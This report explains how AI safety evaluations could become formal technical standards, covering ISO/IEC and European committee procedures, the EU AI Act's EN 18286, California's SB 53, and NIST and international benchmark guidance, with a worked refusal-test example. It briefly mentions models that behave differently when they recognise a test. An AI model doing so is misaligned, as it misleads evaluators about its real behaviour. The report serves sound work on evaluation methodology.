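# Putting AI safety evaluations into technical standards: how standards bodies adopt tests, and what aviation, medicines and cybersecurity show

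## Standards, safety evaluations and certification

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised organisation sets out an agreed way of making, doing or measuring something. Some standards cover products, such as the thread of a screw or the strength of a helmet, and others cover test methods, such as how laboratories crash a car or test a chemical. An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model or system can do something harmful, or tends to. AI developers and government institutes run many such evaluations, often with their own methods, so two results for the same model may not be comparable. Governments and companies want to turn some of these evaluations into technical standards, but they disagree about who should write the tests and how settled a test must be before it becomes a standard.

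### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly. Electropedia (2013, under *standard*) gives the definition as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. According to a note under the definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience.

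The requirements for consensus and recognition mean that a set of test questions a university group posts online is not a standard, however many people use it, and nor is a company's own testing policy. Some scholars prefer a wider definition. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cite one that includes any rule from an expert body on a product's quality or performance, including rules from business consortia and open-source communities. They reject it for their own analysis because it covers too many different kinds of document.

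English speakers also use "standard" for a physical reference, such as a reference weight. French has separate words, *norme* for a written standard and *étalon* for a physical one, and ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2006), the European edition of Guide 2, covers only the *norme*. A fixed set of test questions is somewhat like an *étalon*, which is perhaps why people readily call a popular AI benchmark "the standard".

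Standards are voluntary unless something else makes them binding. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US government's measurement agency, NIST, defends this arrangement on the grounds that voluntary schemes adapt faster to changes in technology and let users allow for their own circumstances.

### Who writes them

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, work through national standards bodies to write formal standards. ISO covers most fields of industry, and IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Most of their AI work goes through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also write formal standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the European ones on AI. Only documents from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards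 Institute, count as European standards under the regulation on standardization adopted by the European Union (2012). IEEE, a professional association of engineers, writes formal standards through its Standards Association and has had projects on the ethics of AI since 2016.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues standards for federal computer systems, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, but its AI documents are voluntary guidelines. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide presentation, makes the same distinction between agency guidelines and standards. NIST contributes to formal AI standards by doing research beforehand, sending experts to the committees and helping people apply the finished standards. Most American standards bodies are private organisations, in which the federal government is one participant among many.

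The government AI institutes do not write formal standards either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates models and signs voluntary agreements with developers for access to models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models and publishes guidance and testing tools. But Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that guidance and benchmarks from such institutes, and from industry groups, often serve much the same purpose as a formal standard. Interviewees gave this overlap as one reason few companies have adopted formal standards.

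### A simple safety evaluation

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 requests that a model should refuse, such as one for a nerve agent recipe or for code to break into a hospital's network. The evaluator sends each request once and sorts the replies. The model refuses 180 requests outright, answers 12 evasively with some general information but no dangerous detail, and complies with 8.

The evaluator now needs a scoring rule, because the same replies from the same model can produce different refusal rates. The rate is 96 per cent (192 out of 200) if evasive replies count as refusals, and 90 per cent if only flat refusals count. If the 200 requests are a random draw from a larger pool, the 96 per cent figure also has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way.

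The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to bring out what the model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include rewording prompts, giving the model tools, or training it further so that it stops refusing. The simplest form is to repeat the request. If a model has a 4 per cent chance of giving way on every attempt, whatever the request, and attempts are independent, an evaluator who makes each request once will report a refusal rate of 96 per cent. An evaluator who makes each request ten times, and counts a refusal only when the model refuses every time, will report about 66 per cent (0.96 to the tenth power).

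That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always complies with the same eight requests and always refuses the others, asking ten times produces the same result as asking once. Only a test that repeats each request can show which pattern holds for a given model.

Elicitation matters even more when a test measures whether a model can do something, such as find a new software flaw, than when it measures whether the model will do something, such as help a stranger exploit one. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the evaluator wrote poor prompts or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have. Evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone. This is less of a problem in helmet testing, because a helmet's strength does not depend on the tester's skill.

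### Vocabulary, test method, pass mark and process

Someone who calls for "a standard" for this refusal test could have any of four things in mind.

| Kind of content | What it settles | In the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What the terms mean | Whether an evasive reply is a "refusal" |
| Test method | How to measure one property, in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it | Which requests to send, how many times, with which model settings, and how to score the replies |
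| Pass mark | What result a product must reach | A refusal rate of at least 95 per cent |
| Process standard | How an organisation must work | The developer tests each model before release, keeps the records and appoints someone to act on them |

The international vocabulary has a separate type of standard for most of these. *Types of standards*, from the Croatian national standards body HZN, lists terminology, testing and process standards. Pass marks have no type of their own and usually appear in a product standard, which sets the requirements a product must meet to be fit for its purpose. A product standard may include the test method or refer to another document for it.

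Testing standards can also cover sampling and statistics, and the refusal test shows why they might need to. A model whose true refusal rate over the whole pool of requests is 94 per cent would still reach a 95 per cent pass mark about one time in three when tested on 200 requests drawn at random. A committee can make this error less likely by requiring more requests or by setting the pass mark above the refusal rate it requires.

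Keeping the four apart is useful because a committee can agree on a test method while its members still disagree about the pass mark, and two governments can apply different pass marks to the same test. It also helps prevent people from reading too much into a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a process standard for managing AI within an organisation, so a certificate to it is evidence about a company's procedures, and nobody can infer a model's refusal rate from it.

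### From a standard to a certificate

Conformity assessment means checking a product or organisation against a standard. ISO/IEC's guide describes a typical sequence: determine the product's characteristics, compare them with the requirements, then give some assurance that they match. In the refusal example, a test laboratory runs the method and reports 96 per cent, and an assessor compares that figure with the pass mark of 95. The assurance can then come from the developer, as a supplier's declaration, or from a third party. Written assurance from a third party is called certification.

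Accreditation helps a buyer or regulator who sees a certificate to trust the people who did the testing and certification. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and records and formally recognises that it is competent to carry out stated tests. It examines certifiers in a similar way. Accreditation bodies themselves follow international standards, and the main one for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains that countries can recognise each other's accreditations and assessments because ISO's documents are the accepted reference, which may spare an exporter a second round of tests abroad.

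However, accreditation covers only whether a laboratory performs a test properly, not whether the test measures the right thing. A competent laboratory can run a poor test correctly, and the resulting certificate will still be valid. Accreditors also need a written method to check a laboratory against, so they have little to examine if an evaluation exists only in the habits of one expert team.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

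Companies adopt some standards out of self-interest, even when no law requires it. A railway that chooses its own gauge, for example, cannot run trains on its neighbour's track. Self-interest is a weaker reason to adopt safety standards, because much of the harm from an unsafe product can fall on people other than its maker. Roberts and Ziosi observe that firms typically need a regulatory, commercial or reputational reason to adopt safety standards.

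The bluntest method is for lawmakers to name a standard in a statute or regulation and make it compulsory. HZN's *References to standards in regulations* calls this an exclusive reference, meaning that following the standard is the only way to comply. Under an indicative reference, following the standard is one of several ways to comply. Lawmakers must also decide whether to cite a particular edition. If they cite one, later revisions have no legal effect until someone amends the regulation. Otherwise, each revision applies without further legislation, which keeps the rule current but lets a standards committee change a legal duty.

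Contracts can also make a standard binding, without legislation. A buyer writes the standard into the terms of purchase, and a supplier who ignores it is in breach. Where a few large buyers dominate a market, their demand for certificates can change practices throughout the supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi suspect that this would be harder in AI, because the customers for general-purpose models are spread across so many sectors.

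The EU relies mainly on the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a harmonised standard in support of a particular law, then reviews the text against that law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. A company may still comply another way and argue its own case. NIST's plan cites a 2016 ruling in which the European Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law, so calling them "voluntary" somewhat understates their legal status.

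This arrangement depends heavily on how legislators word their requirements. The European Union's 2012 regulation called for precise definitions so that standards bodies would not misinterpret the law. The EU's AI Act requires, among other things, an "appropriate level of accuracy", which leaves the committees a good deal to decide. The Commission has requested harmonised standards in ten areas under the Act, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, but all for high-risk AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models, which are at the centre of most debate about dangerous capabilities, can follow a Code of Practice. The Commission has endorsed the Code, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

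A regulator can also accept a standard as a means of compliance, a method of showing that a product meets a legal requirement. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* includes the related idea of a "deemed-to-satisfy provision". Aviation authorities use this approach heavily. The regulation sets the goal, the authority accepts one or more standards as ways to reach it, and an applicant can propose a different method for the authority to judge.

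California chose a lighter rule for advanced AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how the company "approaches" ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The legislature named no standard and set no minimum. The wording apparently allows a developer to satisfy this item by explaining that it found no suitable standard to incorporate. The Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty in stronger terms than the statute uses, as describing how a company "has incorporated" standards.

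The duty is stronger than it first appears because large developers must also comply with their own frameworks. If one fails to, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a developer's commitment in its framework to a particular test method, which may lead a cautious legal department to conclude that it is safer to promise little.

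California's legislature went further for incident reports than for evaluations. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer that opts to follow one of them and does so also counts as complying with the state's rules. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause on standards to California's. Under the amending text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle incorporating standards, but, as in California, they choose which standards to use.

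## How a test method enters a standard and how it is revised

Laws that refer to standards depend on those standards being written, which usually takes years. ISO and IEC committees follow a fixed sequence of drafts and votes, set out in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for committee work (ISO/IEC, 2026). European committees add further steps when a standard supports an EU law. The current edition of Part 1 took effect on 5 October 2026 and gives ISO and IEC one common set of procedures, as ISO (2026) explained to its members beforehand.

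### From proposal to publication

National standards bodies cast the votes. The laboratory that invented a test and the company whose product it measures have no vote, but their experts can join the working group that drafts the text. Some votes are open only to a committee's participating members, which are the countries that commit themselves to its work.

| Stage | Who decides | What it takes | Time |
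|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds of those voting, and promises of experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus | No separate limit |
| Committee draft | The chair, after national bodies comment | Consensus, or two-thirds of participating members if in doubt | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
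| Approval | All national bodies | The same majorities as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC's central offices | Correction of errors only | 6 weeks |

A national body that proposes the refusal test from the previous section has to justify the project, name a leader and supply at least an outline of the text. NIST has begun writing fuller early texts on AI, which it calls "zero drafts", to give committees a head start. Approval requires a two-thirds vote, and at least four participating members must also promise experts, or five in a committee with more than 16 participating members. A committee therefore cannot normally take on a test that has wide support if too few countries can work on it. If the test is too immature, the committee can study it as a preliminary item with no target dates, but ISO and IEC cancel any such item that has not become a proposal within 24 months.

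The working group would then settle the wording of the requests, the number of repeats and the scoring of evasive replies. National bodies comment on the resulting committee draft, and the committee has to answer every comment. Drafts keep circulating until the chair finds consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve an objection, but if they fail they can record it and proceed. The chair therefore has considerable discretion, and can also skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree.

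A draft can clear the first threshold at enquiry and still fail the second. If 30 participating members vote on the refusal test, 21 for and 9 against, the 70 per cent in favour meets the first threshold, but the 30 per cent against fails the second. The draft would pass if ten other national bodies also voted for it, because the nine opponents would then cast only 22.5 per cent of all votes. It would also pass if two of the nine gave no technical reasons, because ISO and IEC discard unexplained negative votes. That would leave 7 against out of 28, exactly a quarter.

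A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the group revises it and usually sends the national bodies a final draft, which nobody can change technically. If someone found during this last vote that a new style of prompt defeated the refusal test, the national bodies would have to either reject the draft or let it be published unchanged and keep the comment for the next review.

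ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months of joining the committee's work programme. The committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. At the default lengths, comment on one committee draft and the enquiry vote take 20 weeks of the 36 months. That leaves the rest for drafting and answering comments, so shorter ballots alone would not speed up a project much. ISO and IEC also pause the deadline while laboratories test the same method and compare results, so a committee need not skip these trials to finish on time.

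### Faster documents

A committee can publish sooner if it accepts a weaker form of agreement. The form closest to a full standard is a technical specification, meant for subjects that are still developing. It skips the enquiry, and only participating members vote on the finished text, in a single eight-week ballot. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes, with no separate limit on votes against, so the 21-to-9 split that defeated the refusal test as a standard would be enough to approve it as a technical specification. Committees may even publish competing specifications, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard. In late 2025, SC 42 was preparing its documents on AI testing as technical specifications, including one on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation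 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting, so a vote of 16 to 14 would pass it. It is meant for urgent market needs, and a committee can write one itself or take over a document that an outside organisation has already published. In the second case, the chair alone can start the ballot. After six years at most, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document, or ISO and IEC withdraw it. Technical reports also pass by simple majority, but they may not contain requirements or recommendations, so a report could describe how laboratories run refusal tests but could not require or recommend running them.

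The October 2026 rules also replaced two older fast-track routes with a single process for adopting an outside document as a full International Standard. The document must fill a recognised gap in the committee's programme. ISO expects the process to be quicker where a suitable text already exists, so it may be the fastest route for a test that a specialist body has already written up in full.

### Reviews and revisions

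From May 2027, ISO will replace its systematic reviews with a system of stability dates. Each published document will carry a stability date, the year until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. Before then, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. The first stability date can be at most five years away, but each confirmation can add up to 12 years, and a committee can confirm a document any number of times. A committee can also choose a much earlier date or reopen a document at any time, so slow reviews result more from the committee's choice or a lack of volunteers than from the rules.

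An amendment changes part of a standard and leaves the rest closed to comment, but the new text goes through the same stages and votes as a new standard. After two amendments, the committee has to issue a new edition. Corrections are quicker but can only fix errors and ambiguities. The Directives expressly rule out using them to update outdated information. Under a new procedure for clarifications, questions are to be answered within four weeks of the group accepting them, but the answers cannot change a requirement.

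These procedures would not suit a refusal test that needed new requests every few months. For documents that change often, the Directives let a committee propose a maintenance agency, a small body with delegated authority to update the content, or keep the standard as a database with its own procedures. A committee might set the sampling and scoring rules in the standard and leave the list of requests to the agency. National bodies would then lose some control over the requests, which are arguably the most important part of the test.

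### The extra European steps

A harmonised standard also needs the European Commission to request it, assess it and cite it. After the request, CEN and CENELEC draft the text, hold a public enquiry and normally put the final version to a Formal Vote of their national members. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into AI standards after a campaign group complained, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They could explain the law and warn of problems, but they could not vote or draft.

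The Commission assesses the finished text against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Any tests must be reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. A safety evaluation whose results depended on each evaluator's skill at writing prompts would probably struggle to meet either condition. Under the same checklist, requirements should concern the product, not its maker's competence or resources. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

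The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) put the average time for these steps at six years, including three for drafting and building consensus, and judged this "much too slow". It also found that most of the harmonised standards then cited in the Official Journal were more than five years old. According to 2024 figures in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, the Commission took 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt a request. Drafting then took 3.1 years for texts that began in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on ISO or IEC work, and submission and citation took another 1.2 years.

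The two sides disagree about the cause. CEN and CENELEC say that European standards with no link to a law take only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft, and they blame the extra legal checks for most of the difference. The Commission lists recurrent quality problems in the drafts among the causes, along with checks that it had to add after court rulings. The comparison cannot settle the disagreement, because standards that support laws may deal with harder or more contested subjects. But according to the figures, starting from an international text added more than a year on average in Europe.

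### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

EN 18286 is a process standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI systems. It is the only standard so far to have completed the European procedure for the Act.

| Date | Step | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the Act | 0 |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on the draft | 29 |
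| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens | 29 |
| 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry closes | 32 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | 41 |

The adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. ETUC's newsletter gives the dates of the working group's unanimous agreement and the close of the enquiry. The enquiry's opening date comes from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, and fits the other dates, since 30 October to 22 January is exactly 12 weeks.

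The process for EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years, about 70 per cent of it before the public could comment on a draft. The enquiry took 84 days, the work between enquiry and adoption 171 days, and citation another 94. The 2024 averages imply about 4.3 years for a text that began in Europe, excluding the time the Commission spends preparing a request, so EN 18286 arrived almost a year sooner than usual. Most of the time saved was at the citation stage, which took about three months instead of the usual 1.2 years.

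### Why the committee ran late

EN 18286 was still late by the Commission's timetable, which seems to have been unrealistic from the start. The original request set a deadline of April 2025 for all the standards, giving JTC 21 about 23 months. In 2024, harmonised standards took 37 months on average and ordinary ones took 31. The committee also began without a final law to work from, because the EU did not publish the AI Act until July 2024, 14 months after the request.

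The committee's secretariat gave its own reasons in a presentation to member states, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries were at the committee's meeting in May 2025, with over 1,000 more in their national committees.

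Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and runs a public tracker of the European drafts, says the Commission was asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". If so, the committee had to do some of the research as well as the standardisation, which seems to conflict with the principle that standards should rest on consolidated results. Smith also notes that delays are common in much older fields. The revision of one European cement standard, for example, has been under way for more than a decade.

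The Commission's own checks added work. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI, to meet Article 17. It objected that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 therefore could not simply adopt that standard.

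In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request and extended the deadline, to August 2026 according to the secretariat. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, but that would have left the committee only two months. If the secretariat's date is right, EN 18286 was the only standard on time.

### The dispute over the October 2025 measures

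On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed any new JTC 21 project without a direct link to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14 to 16 October, they allowed JTC 21 to skip the Formal Vote and publish any draft that had passed its public enquiry. They also asked it to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see those drafts afterwards, for "information and final comments".

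Dropping the Formal Vote is not especially radical, since ISO and IEC also skip their final vote when a draft passes its enquiry and needs no technical changes. The main drawback is the delay in dealing with comments. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, where JTC 21 skips the vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The committee may therefore publish a standard with a serious fault that someone reported during the enquiry.

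The small drafting group moved decisions about wording away from the working groups, which raised a different problem. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people in the process opposed the decision. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that members of the committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the topics on which agreement had been hardest to reach. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels Regulatory Assertiveness Collides with Standards Development Process Diplomacy* reported that other critics called the smaller group less accountable, and that many wanted work to pause until it was clear how the European standards would fit with those of SC 42.

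CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see each draft before its enquiry, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The chair of JTC 21 also drew up a plan for carrying out the decision that, according to ETUC, took the experts' concerns into account. These are real safeguards, but they come late in the process, and it is much harder to change the structure of a finished draft in a final round of comments than to argue about it while someone is writing it.

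EN 18286 offers little evidence on whether the drafting group works, because its working group reached unanimous agreement on the day the boards' meeting began, without help from the new arrangements. The six delayed drafts are a better test. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers still listed every standard for the Act except EN 18286 as under development.

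### The postponement of the Act's duties

The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. These were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to AI built into products that EU law already regulates. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date by 16 months to 2 December 2027 and the second by 12 months to 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

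Legislators gave their reasons in the preamble to *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to member states' delays in setting up their own governance and conformity assessment arrangements. The text does not show whether late standards alone would have been enough.

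The lack of standards did not make a postponement inevitable either. Companies may comply with the Act by other means, though Smith expects this to be more complex and costly. He writes that when the EU brought in cybersecurity rules for radio equipment without a harmonised standard, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment until a standard arrived in 2025. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gap.

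EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that speed, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the first high-risk duties apply under the new dates. Skipping the Formal Vote could save some of that time, but companies would also need time to implement the standard before the deadline.

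## What AI testing standards say so far

By late 2026, the published documents on AI testing in Europe and the United States mostly cover how an organisation should manage its work, or how to run a test well once someone has chosen it. China has a national standard with pass marks for harmful content, but not for dangerous capabilities. The US government has a framework for testing models' hacking ability, but has kept the tests secret.

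### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286 makes companies test their AI systems but does not appear to name any test. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, set out its clauses in a webinar for BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification. By their account, a provider of high-risk AI has to:

- write a strategy for complying with the AI Act, including conformity assessment
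- set requirements for each AI system, then verify and validate the system
- manage its data under written procedures
- keep technical documentation and instructions for use
- monitor each system once it is on the market, and report serious incidents
- communicate with regulators and assessors

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. A company that sells hiring software, for example, would decide how accurate the software must be, choose how to measure that, and keep the results on file. An auditor would then check that the company had done this for each product, because EN 18286 applies to a defined set of AI systems and not just to the company as a whole.

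EN 18286 also defines quality in an unusual way, as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, defines it as the degree to which something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The EN 18286 definition does little to clarify the Act's vaguer requirements, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy".

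The sister standards, which are still drafts, are meant to make them more precise. They cover risk management, bias, data, cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, and duties on logging, transparency and human oversight. If any of them specifies a test, it will probably be prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. In February 2026 ETUC described that draft as containing requirements and guidance, and reported that the working group's final version was due to go to the Commission. The draft on data defines metrics for qualities such as how representative a dataset is.

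EN 18286 names no test, but it was still hard to agree on. ETUC reported that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed its public enquiry on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote. JTC 21's new permission to skip the Formal Vote applied only to drafts that had passed the enquiry, so the committee presumably could not use it here.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow EN 18286 too, but they would get less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider with no high-risk systems, auditors could assess about 47 per cent of the standard as it stands, including the clause on verification and validation. They would have to reinterpret another 37 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent, which includes post-market monitoring, would lose its meaning without the Act's duties. The standard is aimed mainly at one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's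 *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* seems to overstate its effect when it says the standard "changes everything".

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a more general process standard. It covers how an organisation governs its development and use of AI, and lets the organisation choose which of the listed controls to apply. Naderi and colleagues find that it overlaps heavily with EN 18286 on leadership, planning, support and performance review. But it has no equivalent of EN 18286's clauses on reporting serious incidents or dealing with regulators, and its design and testing requirements apply to the organisation's process rather than to each system. CEN and CENELEC opened an enquiry on adopting it as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they do not intend it as a harmonised standard under the Act.

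### ISO/IEC's documents on testing

SC 42's series on testing AI is ISO/IEC 42119. Its overview part, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), explains how to apply the general software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. The committee was still preparing other parts in late 2025, including the one on red teaming. The series covers testing methods and doesn't set a pass mark for models.

Other SC 42 projects come closer to a test method. ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to evaluate software that processes human language. According to ETUC, it includes requirements for implementing particular metrics and for the technical resources an evaluation needs. A third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, was in its final ballot until April 2026. BSI's testing service already uses metrics derived from earlier ISO/IEC documents,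 such as ISO/IEC 4213, which covers measuring how well a model sorts items into categories.

These documents suggest that committees can standardise a measurement when the property is well defined, such as how often a model picks the right category. Their measurements cover how well a system works, not whether someone could misuse it. A newer project, ISO/IEC 26200, is due to define testing methods and performance criteria for large language models, and practices for responsible deployment. SC 42 had approved the project by February 2026, but under the 36-month limit the standard may not reach the approval stage until early 2029.

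### Guidance on running benchmarks

Government institutes have produced more practical advice on testing language models. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that software scores without a person judging each answer. NIST's CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, gives advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST calls them preliminary. They describe how to test but don't require a particular benchmark or set a pass mark.

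NIST has also published AI 800-3, a document on its statistical methods for benchmark results. The agency has begun testing models on data it keeps hidden, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The international network of government AI institutes, known as NAAIMES, builds on the draft of AI 800-2. The network has ten members: nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the European Union. Its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It takes them through the work in order:

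1. Define why the evaluation is happening and exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures it, and check that the questions are neither too easy nor likely to be in the model's training data.
3. Write a protocol for the prompts, settings and scoring.
4. Experiment with prompts and settings to bring out the model's ability.
5. Run the evaluation, starting with small trials, and keep full logs.
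6. Look for faults, such as a model that found the answers online or behaved differently because it recognised a test.

The instructions on elicitation are the most specific. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same questions used for the final score can overstate the model's ability, because the prompts may suit only those questions. The network therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With a 200-question benchmark, an evaluator might use 4 questions for experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large benchmark can keep more for the final score.

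Evaluators should also record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they rejected. They should score every model in the same way, but they may use different prompts for different models if they want to find the best each can do. The guidance makes elicitation easier to inspect, but it does not specify how much effort evaluators should put in. Two laboratories could follow it and still report different scores for the same model, though a reader could see from the logs what each had done. The guidance is useful for research, but it probably falls short of the European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards.

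The guidance also leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous AI. It excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents, assessments that need a subject expert, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do a task better than, say, an internet search would. It explicitly excludes refusal tests, such as the 200-request example in the first section. It would cover an automated set of questions about hacking but not how to interpret the results, so the network gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

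The institutes know about the gaps. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity, meaning roughly that the result is sound and holds outside the test.

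### NIST's zero drafts

Neither NIST's guidance nor the network's is a formal standard. NIST's zero drafts are meant to become formal standards, although other people will finish them. NIST describes the process in these steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks outsiders which to choose and what to include.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each chosen topic.
3. It collects comments and writes a first full draft.
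4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST began the pilot in March 2025 and chose two topics. The first is how developers should document models and datasets, and NIST published a full public draft on it in July 2026. The second is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on an outline for this second topic until September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 its website still listed only the outline.

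After step 5, NIST will send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States at SC 42, according to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). The draft will advance only if INCITS/AI decides to propose it and SC 42 decides to take it up. It will then go through the usual drafts and votes, in which NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor from a national body.

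NIST will leave specific test methods out of the draft's main text because, it says, the field "is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". It plans to define the main terms and set out how an organisation should decide what to measure, choose an approach and report the limits of its findings. An appendix will list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses, though NIST calls the list "necessarily incomplete". NIST has asked reviewers whether it should handle methods differently, so this could change.

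NIST's definitions may turn out to be the most useful part of its work on AI testing. NIST uses "evaluation" broadly to mean judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a kind of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Sending a model 200 fixed requests and scoring the replies by a written rule would count as testing. An expert who invents new attacks in response to the model's answers would be doing evaluation, but arguably not testing. NIST also says that people in AI use "red teaming" inconsistently, both with each other and with other fields.

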